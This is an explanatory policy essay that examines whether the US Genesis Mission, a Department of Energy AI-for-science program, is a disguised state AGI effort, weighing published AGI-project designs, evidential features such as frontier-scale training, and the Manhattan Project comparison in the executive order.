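# Is the Genesis Mission a Disguised State AGI Program?

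## What is the Genesis Mission, and why do some people suspect an AGI program?

The Genesis Mission is a United States government program that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to speed up scientific research. President Donald Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by signing Executive Order 14363, which appears in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Department of Energy leads the program. Its 17 national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and do a large share of the country's physics and materials research. Some also design and maintain US nuclear weapons.

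The order compares the Mission to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems take part in the Mission. Some readers have concluded that the government has in effect entered a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Who runs the Mission and what it is building

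The order makes the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, responsible for carrying out the Mission within his department and lets him delegate daily operations to a senior political appointee. Wright chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, who had earlier run IBM's research division. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership". He coordinates the other participating agencies and issues guidance to keep the work in line with national objectives (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*). The national laboratories lead five working teams. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a set of laboratory slides, lists the teams' responsibilities, including computing infrastructure, AI models and partnerships with outside organizations.

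Their main job is to build the American Science and Security Platform ("the Platform"). The order lists its parts: supercomputers and secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models for particular sciences, simulation and design tools, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own), and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls the result a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a closed-loop search for a new battery material, for example, a model trained on past measurements proposes candidates, and simulations on a supercomputer rule out most of them. A robotic laboratory makes and measures the rest, and the results go back into the model, which proposes the next batch.

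The Department of Energy's launch announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), sets a goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within ten years, which is about 7 percent growth a year. It does not say how productivity or impact would be measured. Gil repeated the doubling goal at an Amazon Web Services event, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Kratsios went further in a press call on launch day, predicting that discoveries that now take years would take days or even hours, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*.

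The announcement names three areas of work: energy, discovery science and national security, which includes using AI to keep the nuclear stockpile safe and reliable. Within these areas, the order told the department to list at least 20 "challenges" of national importance, in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and semiconductors, and the published list has 26. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that the department should clarify whether the Platform is mainly for general scientific use or for those challenges. Because this is unclear, people have more room to guess at what the Platform is really for.

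The Mission also grew out of earlier science policy. *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank, traces it partly to the administration's AI Action Plan, which includes a goal of revitalizing American science. It also cites a March 2025 letter in which Trump urged Kratsios to renew the country's capacity for breakthrough innovation.

Trump signed the order on 24 November 2025. In February 2026 the department launched an industry consortium. *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18* (Duraisamy, 2026) describes a summit that month attended by more than 400 people from universities, laboratories, agencies and philanthropy. On 22 July the department announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners, according to its program page, *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2025). The first project awards also came in July, and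 universities began to publicize their shares, as in *Texas A&M University joins the Genesis Mission to transform science* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026). Further awards and company pledges followed in October. In November, days before the first anniversary, Gil reviewed the results so far in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

### General AI and AI for science

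AGI has no agreed test. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* defines it economically, as the ability to replace human cognitive labor, which is close to the definition above. Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Many people who expect AGI expect superintelligence soon after it, because an AI that can do AI research could help build a better AI, which could then help build an even better one. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy center, points out that developers at the AI company Anthropic already use its model, Claude, to help write software for new versions of Claude. The article calls taking people out of that process altogether "a big if".

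A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier company trains such models. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models can draft a contract, debug a program and discuss a chemistry paper. Most observers expect that if anyone builds AGI soon, it will come from work on frontier models.

A scientific foundation model is a large model that researchers train on data from one or more sciences and then adapt to many tasks in those fields. One such model might be trained on protein sequences, another on measurements of the hot gas inside a fusion reactor. The fusion model could be very good at predicting when the gas will become unstable but unable to write a letter. The order asks for "domain-specific" models of this kind.

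Building AGI is technically different from building AI for science, but the Mission does not fit entirely into either category. An agent that reads papers, plans an experiment and writes the code to run it needs general abilities, and the department listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its collaborators from the start.

Part of the disagreement about the Mission also comes from different beliefs about AGI, which no document about the Mission can settle. Perry World House observes that if AGI could learn and do everything, building it would be the only scientific problem that matters, since AGI could then solve the others. People who believe this will read "accelerate all of science" as a description of AGI, while others will read it as a plan for better simulations and faster laboratories.

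### The suspicion in print

Talk of a government AGI project predates the Genesis Mission. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his widely read 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would end up running AGI development. He expected this to happen as it had with the Manhattan Project, with scientists first coming to believe that AGI was possible and the government then finding the security stakes too high to stay out. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like program for AGI. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) rejected that model in favor of the Apollo program, but it still discussed how to run an "AGI mega-project". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025)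 argued for deeper government involvement because of espionage, saying that China had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier AI company.

A year after the commission's recommendation, the president signed an order that mentioned the Manhattan Project, a race for dominance in AI, and national security. Readers who had followed the earlier debate could easily interpret the order as the start of an AGI program.

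The most substantial statement of the suspicion is "Is America Really at War Over AI?", a column published in the week of the order by CAFE, a legal-commentary site built around the podcasts of former federal prosecutor Preet Bharara. According to the column, the Mission "assumes" that the United States is competing with China to build the most powerful AI, "the so-called race to AGI". The column uses this premise to argue that China is pursuing dominance differently, by deploying industrial robots (more than 295,000 by 2024, against about 50,000 in the United States), processing about 90 percent of the world's rare earth minerals, and giving capable AI models to developing countries. It asserts the Mission's connection to AGI without offering evidence about what the Mission's models are or where its money goes.

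The column mainly criticizes the Mission as "industrial policy with national security branding". It objects that the president launched a project of this scale without asking Congress to authorize it, and that the government will choose which companies benefit and settle the commercial terms later. These objections do not depend on whether the Mission is an AGI program.

Popular technology sites were blunter. Eseandre Mordi, on the site AIgazine, announced the Mission as "a major push to speed up AGI development". The article goes on to describe specialized models for key scientific areas, automated experiments and shorter research timelines, but it doesn't explain how these would produce a general intelligence. David Reichwein, in *Project Armageddon*, a newsletter essay predicting that the Mission will fail, calls it a $500 billion plan for "one centralized AGI platform". The order doesn't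 contain that figure or the term AGI, and it commits no money. Stork.AI's *America's AI Manhattan Project Is Here*, a company blog post, calls the Mission "a secret AI initiative", although the White House had announced it with a signing, a fact sheet and a press call.

Other outlets wrote about a race without mentioning AGI in their headlines. Typical examples are TechRadar's *The Trump Administration just launched its own plan for global AI dominance* and Slashdot's *Trump Launches Genesis Mission, a Manhattan Project-Level AI Push*. One commenter on the Slashdot story suspected something more ordinary, a "grift scheme". Researchers have also used grand language. Duraisamy, writing as a participant and not as a critic, called the Mission "the de-facto National AI effort for the US". Out of context, a reader could easily take that phrase to describe a national AGI project.

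### Three claims in one phrase

"Disguised AGI program" can mean at least three things, and people who use phrases like it seldom say which.

The secrecy claim is that officials are trying to build AGI now and are hiding it. If this were true, the government would be running or paying for the training of a general system, with the fusion and materials projects as cover, and the public description of the Mission would be false.

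The open-race claim is that the Mission's visible activity is already a contest with China over general AI capability, and that "science" is the attractive way to present it. This claim doesn't depend on a hidden project, so anyone could check it by looking at what the Mission funds and trains.

The conversion claim is that a later president, or this one after a scare, could turn the Mission's computers, data, security arrangements and company agreements to building AGI. Someone who makes this claim can accept that the Mission is currently a science program, not a disguised AGI program, and that everyone in charge of it is sincere.

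Most of the published suspicion falls under the open-race claim. This includes CAFE's column and the articles by Mordi and Reichwein, who treat AGI as the announced purpose. The Stork.AI post uses the word "secret" but describes no hidden project. Aschenbrenner's forecast is closest to the conversion claim, but he made it before the Mission existed.

The claims need separate evidence, because a fact supports a claim only to the extent that it would be surprising if the claim were false. The order's language about a race is weak evidence for the claim that the government is in an open capabilities race. A government in such a race would talk that way, but so would a science agency that wants money from Congress. The language is almost no evidence for the secrecy claim, because officials hiding an AGI project would have good reason not to advertise a race.

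The order does not mention AGI. This is some evidence against an open race to AGI, since governments usually name the goal when they want public support, but it is not evidence against a secret program, because anyone drafting a cover story would leave the term out. Official documents are therefore a poor test of secrecy. Chips, electricity use and the movements of a few thousand specialized engineers are better tests because they are hard to hide at the scale of frontier AI. Openness in the Mission's scientific work would be limited evidence against a secret program. McKenzie reported that Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler had called for the data, methods, code and outputs of AI-assisted science to be open to public scrutiny. If the Mission's projects meet that standard, they are unlikely to be a cover for anything, but a classified project could still exist elsewhere in the department.

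The weapons laboratories had classified computers for decades before the Mission, so the existence of these machines is very little evidence that anyone is secretly training AGI on them. They are directly relevant to the conversion claim, though, because a later government could redirect them. The same is true of any large new machine the department buys, because the conversion claim requires only that the machine be suitable, while the secrecy claim requires that somebody be using it for AGI now. If every model the Mission trains turned out to be narrow, that would seriously weaken the open-race claim but barely affect the conversion claim, because a government could still use the same computers for AGI later.

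That makes the conversion claim easy to assert. Nearly any large public investment in computing could be converted to something, and Washington has other ways to gain control over AI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that the United States is already on a path of "soft nationalization", in which the state gains control over AI companies through steps short of owning them. Its example is from 2023, two years before the Mission, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to place requirements on developers of powerful models. A future government could extend such control without using the Platform. The conversion claim is therefore informative about the Mission only if the Mission makes a state AGI program easier, faster or more likely than it would have been anyway.

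## What features would mark a government program as a race to AGI?

Several designs for a government AGI program were published before Trump signed the order, some by writers who wanted such a program and others by writers who only expected one. The designs make a fair test because nobody could have shaped them to fit the Mission. A real program would probably have the features that most of the designs share. If the designs disagree about a feature, its absence from the Mission means less.

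### What the published designs ask for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve, lists an AGI program first among its ten key recommendations. It asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most writers call superintelligence.

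The recommendation calls for giving the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also calls for a "DX" rating for the things AI development needs. DX is the top level in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government move defense orders to the front of the line. A factory with a DX-rated order for chips or electrical transformers has to fill it before its other orders. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. The *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* from SCSP, a Washington think tank, also proposed "moonshot" programs for AGI modeled on efforts like the Manhattan Project.

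The recommendation does not specify who would run the program or how. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is more specific. It predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government would probably work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, possibly through a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies, and would not need to take them over formally. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The project would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster and then use vast numbers of AI systems to do AI research, making a decade's progress in a year.

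Little of the political part of this forecast has come true so far. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review on a personal blog, reports that as of May 2026 the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not passed yet, though.

Jeremie Harris and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They concluded that if a single department oversaw a national project, it would probably have to be the Department of Energy. They cited its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and nuclear nonproliferation, but noted that it had limited experience with the kind of machine that trains modern AI. Their conclusion is weak support for the suspicion that the Mission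 is a disguised AGI program, because the department also runs the national laboratories and would be the natural home for an AI-for-science program as well.

The Harrises wanted a new data center far from cities, with vetted staff. Teams studying the question had tentatively concluded that existing data centers could not be made secure enough. The Harrises thought a national project would cost significantly more every year than the $300 billion the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

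Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, assumed that the government had already taken direct control of AGI development and asked how to make that less dangerous. She took no position on whether such a takeover was likely or wise. In her design, a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress would have to approve each major step by a supermajority, such as starting a training run or using the finished model inside the project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The board would also limit how far AI systems could speed up the project's own research, and a separate division would track rivals' progress.

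Finding these precautions in a program that was supposed to be about fusion and materials would be strong evidence of a race to AGI. Not finding them would be much weaker evidence against one, because a government could race without them.

Chessen and Martell wanted a national AGI effort too, but a public, civilian-led one. They proposed spreading AI through the economy, building practical civilian applications and funding alternatives to the current approach to AI. They also called for safety research, a national data infrastructure, more electricity and careful diplomacy with China. They estimated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today.

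Their proposal shows that an AGI program could be open, so the test cannot require secrecy. It also includes data, electricity and practical applications, which any large AI-for-science program would need even if nobody involved cared about AGI. Those parts are therefore poor evidence either way.

### Would a government need to run the project itself?

There is a good argument that a government racing to AGI would not build its own project. Private companies are already trying to build AGI with their investors' money. A government that wants an American company to build it first can speed up permits for power plants and data centers, buy access to the resulting models, and leave the rest to the companies. Its own project would compete with them for the same chips and researchers.

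The Harrises accept much of this, even though they wrote a plan for a national project. In *America's Superintelligence Project* they say private incentives have done "a great job so far" of driving AI capabilities. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that it could run such a project well day to day. AI moves too fast, and agencies are not set up to make large bets on people and equipment quickly. The government would also struggle to pay. The $300 billion cloud companies were expected to spend in 2025 was almost 20 percent of federal discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

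If this argument is right, the starting probability of a hidden state program should be low, and officials could care a great deal about AGI without ever launching a program to build it.

The main reply is that a private company's model could be stolen. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company could spend $100 billion on training and have the result stolen in a single breach. The Harrises describe a scenario that several security professionals considered a real possibility, in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, China copies its work and sabotages its further progress, and Chinese companies finish the job. The United States would then have gained nothing from being ahead. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that a private company probably could not withstand the full force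 of Chinese espionage, and that it would need help from the intelligence agencies, extreme vetting of its staff, and physical protection for its data centers.

In a race, a developer that wants to protect its model weights also has to protect its buildings from sabotage. One special forces operator told the Harrises that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a $2 billion data center. The center's security lead estimated that it would take at least six months to get the facility running again. The owner would then have to stop work or move the model to a less secure site, where it would be easier to steal.

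Congress has taken technology theft seriously. At a June 2026 House hearing, witnesses said that decades of such theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report finding that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

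That finding supports a state project less than it first appears to. Extraction usually means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. It doesn't require stealing weights, so a guarded data center would not prevent it as long as the company kept selling access to the model. The committee's recommendations include sharing information about threats, penalizing illicit extraction and building an American alternative to China's freely downloadable models. Companies could keep building frontier models under all of these.

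The theft argument mainly shows that a government might have to guard the companies, not that it should train the models. The Harrises themselves settle on a partnership in which companies do the technical work, investors keep paying for capabilities, and the government pays for security, control and oversight. A state AGI program might therefore consist mostly of security rules, vetted staff and protected data centers at private companies, with no federal training run. Anyone looking for one has to examine the government's agreements with companies as well as its own computers.

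### Eight features to look for

The table lists eight features that appear in the designs or follow from them, with observations that would count for and against an AGI program.

| Feature | Would count for | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| General capability as the aim | Orders, budgets or contracts that set AGI as a goal or pay for progress on general tests | Goals in particular sciences, such as a better battery material |
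| Frontier-scale training under state direction | Officials decide the size, data and schedule of a general model's training run, on the scale of the leading companies' runs | Federal computers train much smaller scientific models, run simulations or run models that companies have already trained |
| Recruitment of frontier researchers | Dozens of leading researchers leave AI companies for government posts or a secure site | The staff are mostly laboratory scientists, with company engineers helping them use products |
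| Money to match | Tens of billions of dollars a year or more for general AI | Budgets far below one frontier company's, divided among many scientific projects |
| Compartmented secrecy | Work on general models moves behind security clearances, and each person knows only their own part | Open competitions for funding, published methods and wide university participation |
| Command over private labs | The government can order companies to merge, to train particular models or to hand over computing power | Voluntary agreements that companies can refuse or leave |
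| Automation of AI research | The program's AI agents design and train the next generation of general models | The program's agents work on chemistry, physics or engineering |
| Denial of results to rivals | Officials restrict the program's models and methods, or try to slow down rival projects | The program releases models and data that foreign researchers can use |

The second feature is the closest to essential, because a program cannot be racing to AGI unless somebody in it is training frontier general models. If federal employees are not training them, companies must be doing so under government command. A program that lacked both the second and sixth features would therefore not be a state AGI program in any useful sense, though it might still help the companies that are racing.

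"Frontier scale" is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the amount that qualifies keeps rising. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. She also cites a forecast that by 2030 it will be possible to train models with 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. A fixed threshold would soon include ordinary projects, so it makes more sense to compare a government program with the largest training runs that companies are carrying out at the time.

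Reserving most of a federal computer for a long period to train a general model would be a sign of a race to AGI. The computer's size alone is not enough to show this, because a laboratory could use a very large machine to simulate nuclear explosions or to run a company's finished model for thousands of scientists.

Such a run would be hard to hide. Everyone the Harrises consulted, including people from the intelligence community and the Department of Energy, agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much electricity to conceal from adversaries. Intelligence specialists told them that splitting the work among sites in different states would leave the connections too vulnerable. The building might also look unusual, because the Harrises wanted designers to separate the servers from the inner and outer walls to stop spies from reading the computers' electromagnetic emissions. Investigators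 could look for a large, remote, oddly shaped data center with a power supply that no announced project explains.

Researchers are easier to track than equipment. The core team in Aschenbrenner's forecast has only a few hundred people, many of whom would have public careers, published papers and former colleagues who talk. It is normal for a few advisers to move into government, but if the senior members of several companies' training teams stopped publishing and moved to the same town, that would be hard to explain as anything but a government AGI program.

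Federal spending near Chessen and Martell's $100 billion or the Harrises' $300 billion would be strong evidence of a race to AGI, because both figures are far beyond an ordinary science budget. Low spending is harder to interpret, because investors might be paying instead and because programs can start small. According to Aschenbrenner, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 in the early days of US atomic research. A low first-year budget is therefore better evidence of what the program is now than of what it will become.

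Secrecy is evidence of a race to AGI only if it covers general models, since scientists mostly have no need to hide a tool that reads papers and writes code. Weapons laboratories routinely divide classified work into compartments, and would do so with or without an AGI program. Openness is only weak evidence against the kind of open race that Chessen and Martell wanted.

A government's control over AI companies can range from buying a service to testing models for dangers, forbidding a model's release, or ordering a company to build one. Only an order to build is clear evidence of a race, because powers to stop or delay a model are just as useful to a government that wants to slow AI down. The legal basis for such an order would probably be the Defense Production Act. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the president may be able to use the act to make companies accept contracts and to control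 the supply of essential goods. If the government claimed enough computing power this way, companies could not train frontier models outside its project, even without formal nationalization. She adds that whether the act could be used like this in practice is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Automating AI research is the feature that most clearly separates a race to superintelligence from a science program. Identifying it takes some care, because the same model may plan battery experiments or AI experiments depending on its instructions, so the evidence is the task an agent is assigned. An agent that tunes a fusion model is doing a little AI research, which is no cause for alarm. The sign of a race is an agent whose job is to make the next general model better at making its successor, as Aschenbrenner described.

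The last feature is the hardest to observe. The Harrises put delaying China's progress first among their three strategies, ahead of securing and advancing American research, and they redacted most of the details. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to lead a nonproliferation system for superintelligence, as it did for nuclear weapons. The public can see export controls on chips, but these predate the Mission and have several purposes. They would be better evidence if the government tied them to a model it was building.

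### How much each observation should count

Some of these features are much stronger evidence than others. The strength of each depends on how much more likely we would be to observe it if there were an AGI program than if there weren't. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates about the Mission.

Grand rhetoric about a race is weak evidence of an AGI program if governments with ambitious science programs often use it too. Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent probability, or odds of 1 to 19, that a government science program is really an AGI program. Suppose also that 90 percent of governments with AGI programs would use such rhetoric, and that 60 percent of governments with ambitious science programs would do the same. The rhetoric is then 1.5 times as likely under an AGI program, so it raises the odds to 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7 percent.

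Suppose this person instead learns that the government has reserved a frontier-scale cluster for training general models. Perhaps half of AGI programs would have done this by the end of their first year, compared with 5 percent of science programs. The discovery is 10 times as likely under an AGI program, so the odds become 10 to 19 and the probability rises to just under 35 percent.

Even then, a science program remains the more likely explanation because the starting probability of a race to AGI was so low. Someone who started at 20 percent would end at about 71 percent after the same discovery. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a program, and on how strong each fact is as evidence, and still reach opposite conclusions.

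Failing to find a cluster has a smaller effect in this example. It lowers the probability from 5 percent to about 3 percent, because half of the real AGI programs would not have a cluster yet either. Failing to find one after five years would lower the probability more.

Speeches that repeat the same comparison should also not count as separate evidence. If ten speeches were wrongly counted separately, and each multiplied the odds by 1.5, they would raise the probability from 5 percent to about 75 percent. Once officials have settled on a comparison, they repeat it, and journalists repeat it after them. A tenth speech is almost equally likely whether or not the program is a race to AGI, so it adds almost nothing. A reserved cluster and a contract that pays for general capability would be more independent evidence, because different people usually have to approve them and each commits government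 resources.

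## What do the Manhattan Project comparison and the "Super Intelligence" label show?

The comparison with the Manhattan Project comes from the first paragraph of Section 1 of the order. Most of the suspicion about the Mission's wording rests on that paragraph and a few phrases near it. Section 1 gives Trump's reasons for the order but no instructions. Sections 2 to 6 assign work to named officials, often with a deadline. Phrases in those later sections are better evidence of what the Mission is for, because officials have to act on them.

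### The wording of the order

Section 1 describes the United States as in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI development. It says the Mission will combine the work of laboratories, companies and universities "to achieve dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". Section 3 directs the Energy Secretary to provide computers that can support "large-scale model training, simulation, and inference". Inference means running a trained model.

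The phrase about training deserves the most weight of these because it is an instruction and a state AGI program would need frontier-scale training somewhere. But "large-scale" has no fixed meaning. A laboratory could use the term for a weather model trained on decades of satellite data, even if the training used a tiny fraction of the computing behind a frontier model. The order also does not call for a general-purpose model. Under the same list, the Platform should offer "domain-specific foundation models" for the sciences it covers, and Section 1 similarly promises "scientific foundation models".

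The race sentence is vaguer than it looks when quoted alone. The order doesn't name China or any other rival, and it doesn't define dominance, which could mean having the best models, selling the most chips or making the most discoveries. The next sentence lists steps the administration had already taken to win the race, including the AI Action Plan, and mentions the plan's support for AI-enabled science. In context, the race covers the administration's whole AI policy, and the Mission is one contribution to it. The text allows CAFE's reading that the race is to build the most powerful AI, but doesn't require it.

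The phrase "dramatic acceleration in AI development" is harder to explain away, because someone who only wanted faster fusion research would have little reason to promise faster AI development as well. The innocent reading is that training a fusion model is itself AI development. An intermediate possibility is that the Mission could speed up the race to AGI without anyone in it working on AGI. The order requires the Mission's challenges to cover six fields, including semiconductors, and a project that produced better chips would help every company trying to build AGI.

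Section 2 of the order creates the Mission and states its purpose, "to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery". The word "application" suggests that scientists will use AI as a tool, and the stated goal is discovery. This statement of purpose is the closest the order comes to limiting what the Mission may do.

The limit is weak as law, though. Trump or a successor could change it by signing another order. Under section 7, the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court against the government, so an outsider could not use it to stop the department from training a general model. A change might not need a new order, because section 4 requires the secretary to update the list of challenges every year to reflect "emerging national needs". A future secretary could add a challenge that called for much more general AI. This matters for the conversion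 claim, but it is little evidence of what the Mission is doing now.

The deadlines are more informative, because they show what Trump expected officials to produce. Wright had 90 days to identify the computers available to the Mission, 120 days to choose a first set of data and models, and 240 days to review the government's robotic laboratories. Within 270 days he had to try to demonstrate a first working version of the Platform on at least one of the challenges. The order also requires a yearly report to the president on matters such as scientific advances, publications, prototypes, company partnerships and the participation of student researchers, but it doesn't require Wright to report progress toward general capability. These would be strange requirements if Trump had wanted AGI from the department.

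The order's omission of AGI is more significant because its drafters had suitable language available. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation included the goal of AGI, multiyear contracts and a priority rating for AI supplies. An administration openly racing to AGI could have copied these, but the order contains none of them.

### What the Manhattan comparison claims

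The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and compares the two in no other respect. It does not say that the Mission will resemble the wartime project in organization or secrecy, or that it will produce a decisive weapon.

The same sentence gives a more ordinary reason for the comparison. It calls the Manhattan Project "a critical basis" for the founding of the Department of Energy and its laboratories. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two of the laboratories now working on the Mission, began as Manhattan Project sites. A president who gives these institutions a large new task is likely to mention their most famous project, whatever the task.

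*President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, which the White House released the day Trump signed the order, describes the Mission as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program" and doesn't mention the Manhattan Project. In the same release, Kratsios says the Mission connects scientific data with "the most advanced American AI", which sounds like a plan to use models that American companies have already built.

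The choice of Apollo is some evidence that the White House was not attached to the idea of a secret weapons project. It isn't evidence against an open race, because Apollo was a race against a rival, with one goal that everybody understood, and Chessen and Martell chose it as the model for their public AGI effort. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both large, urgent, expensive and successful, and that is probably most of what the speechwriters wanted to convey.

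### How the Mission differs from the wartime project

The Manhattan Project had a single goal, to build a usable atomic bomb before Germany did. Its scientists tried several ways of producing the uranium and plutonium they needed, all for the same weapon, and a desert test could show whether they had succeeded.

The Institute for Progress observes that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26", referring to the Mission's list of challenges. It wanted to persuade the department to choose fewer challenges so that Congress could judge the results, but the point also bears on whether the Mission is a disguised AGI program. The challenges include predicting water supplies, cleaning up nuclear waste and lowering the cost of running buildings. When the department invited researchers to apply for funding, it listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges. People racing toward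 one goal don't usually divide their program like this.

The Institute also found that the challenges came largely from research already under way at the national laboratories. The nuclear energy challenge, for example, builds on Idaho National Laboratory's work on digital twins, computer models that imitate real equipment closely enough for engineers to test changes on them. The Biden administration had proposed a similar AI-for-science program, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, which never got past the planning stage. Much of the Mission's content is therefore older than the order's language about a race, which makes it less likely that officials invented the science as a cover for something else.

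If officials were counting on AGI to meet all 26 challenges, the department would likely be concentrating its effort on one general system. Evidence of that should appear in the models it trains and the computers it buys.

Secrecy is another large difference. The Army divided the wartime work so that most people knew only their own part. Most of the tens of thousands of workers who ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making until the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Harry Truman learned the details of the project only after he became president in April 1945.

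The Mission began with a public signing. The order calls for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships at the laboratories, with access to the Platform. It also directs Kratsios to look for chances to work with scientists in other countries. Nobody would design a secret project this way, although one could exist alongside the public project. The order has rules on classified information and on vetting the Platform's users, but the weapons laboratories would need those for any shared computer system.

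The two efforts differ most in command. From September 1942, one Army general, Leslie Groves, ran the Manhattan Project. He could use the highest wartime priority rating to get scarce materials ahead of other users, and companies such as DuPont built and ran factories for him under government contracts. Neither Wright nor Kratsios has comparable authority over the Mission. Wright's covers only his own department, and the other agencies take part within their existing missions and budgets. Under the order, officials are to encourage those agencies to adopt suitable security measures, not require them to.

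The order provides for cooperative research agreements and similar partnerships with companies. It gives nobody the power to make a company train a model, merge with a competitor or hand over its computers. A president who wanted a real Manhattan Project for AI would need to get those powers elsewhere, such as from the Defense Production Act, which the order does not invoke.

### Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" and Gibbons's critique

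Wright's own use of the comparison is more suggestive than the order's. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article in the national security outlet War on the Rocks, reports that he called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025. He was describing the competition over AI itself, not the Mission, which Trump created nine months later. Wright now runs the Mission, which some people suspect is part of that competition.

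The remark shows that Wright already thought of AI as a national contest in which his department had a role, but not what he thought the department should build. He was also speaking at a laboratory that exists because of the first Manhattan Project, where the phrase would have been a natural one to use. Because Wright was already making the comparison before the order, his remark and the order's comparison should not count as separate evidence.

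Gibbons gives another reason to discount the comparison. She describes the likeness between AI and nuclear weapons as "ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media, and says it has won out over at least fifty other analogies for AI. People use it to argue for an AGI race, as the commission did, and also for treaties and international inspectors that would restrain one. An official's use of the comparison is therefore very weak evidence of whether that official supports a race.

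Gibbons's main complaint is that the analogy is leading AI policy in the wrong direction. One of her examples is that the US president alone has the authority to launch nuclear weapons, while the comparable decisions about advanced AI are made by heads of companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for instance, choose when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm would also come about differently, through the many people who might misuse a model after its release. Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility.

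Her example shows how little the current arrangement resembles the wartime one. The government owned the bomb in 1945 and decided what to do with it, whereas private companies own the frontier models in 2026. A state AGI program on the Manhattan pattern would have to put those models under government ownership and control, which a comparison in the order's opening paragraph does not do.

Still, if Gibbons is right that the analogy influences policy, officials who keep calling AI a second Manhattan Project may become more willing to create one, especially after a frightening advance by China. The comparison would then matter more as a possible cause of a future AGI program than as a sign of an existing one.

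### The government renames AI

On 29 September 2026, ten months after launching the Genesis Mission, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". The order's text is on the White House page *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and lawyers and reporters identify it as Executive Order 14434. Official announcements have since described the Mission as advancing "Super Intelligence". Anyone who knows the usual meaning of superintelligence could take this as an open admission that the Mission aims to build it.

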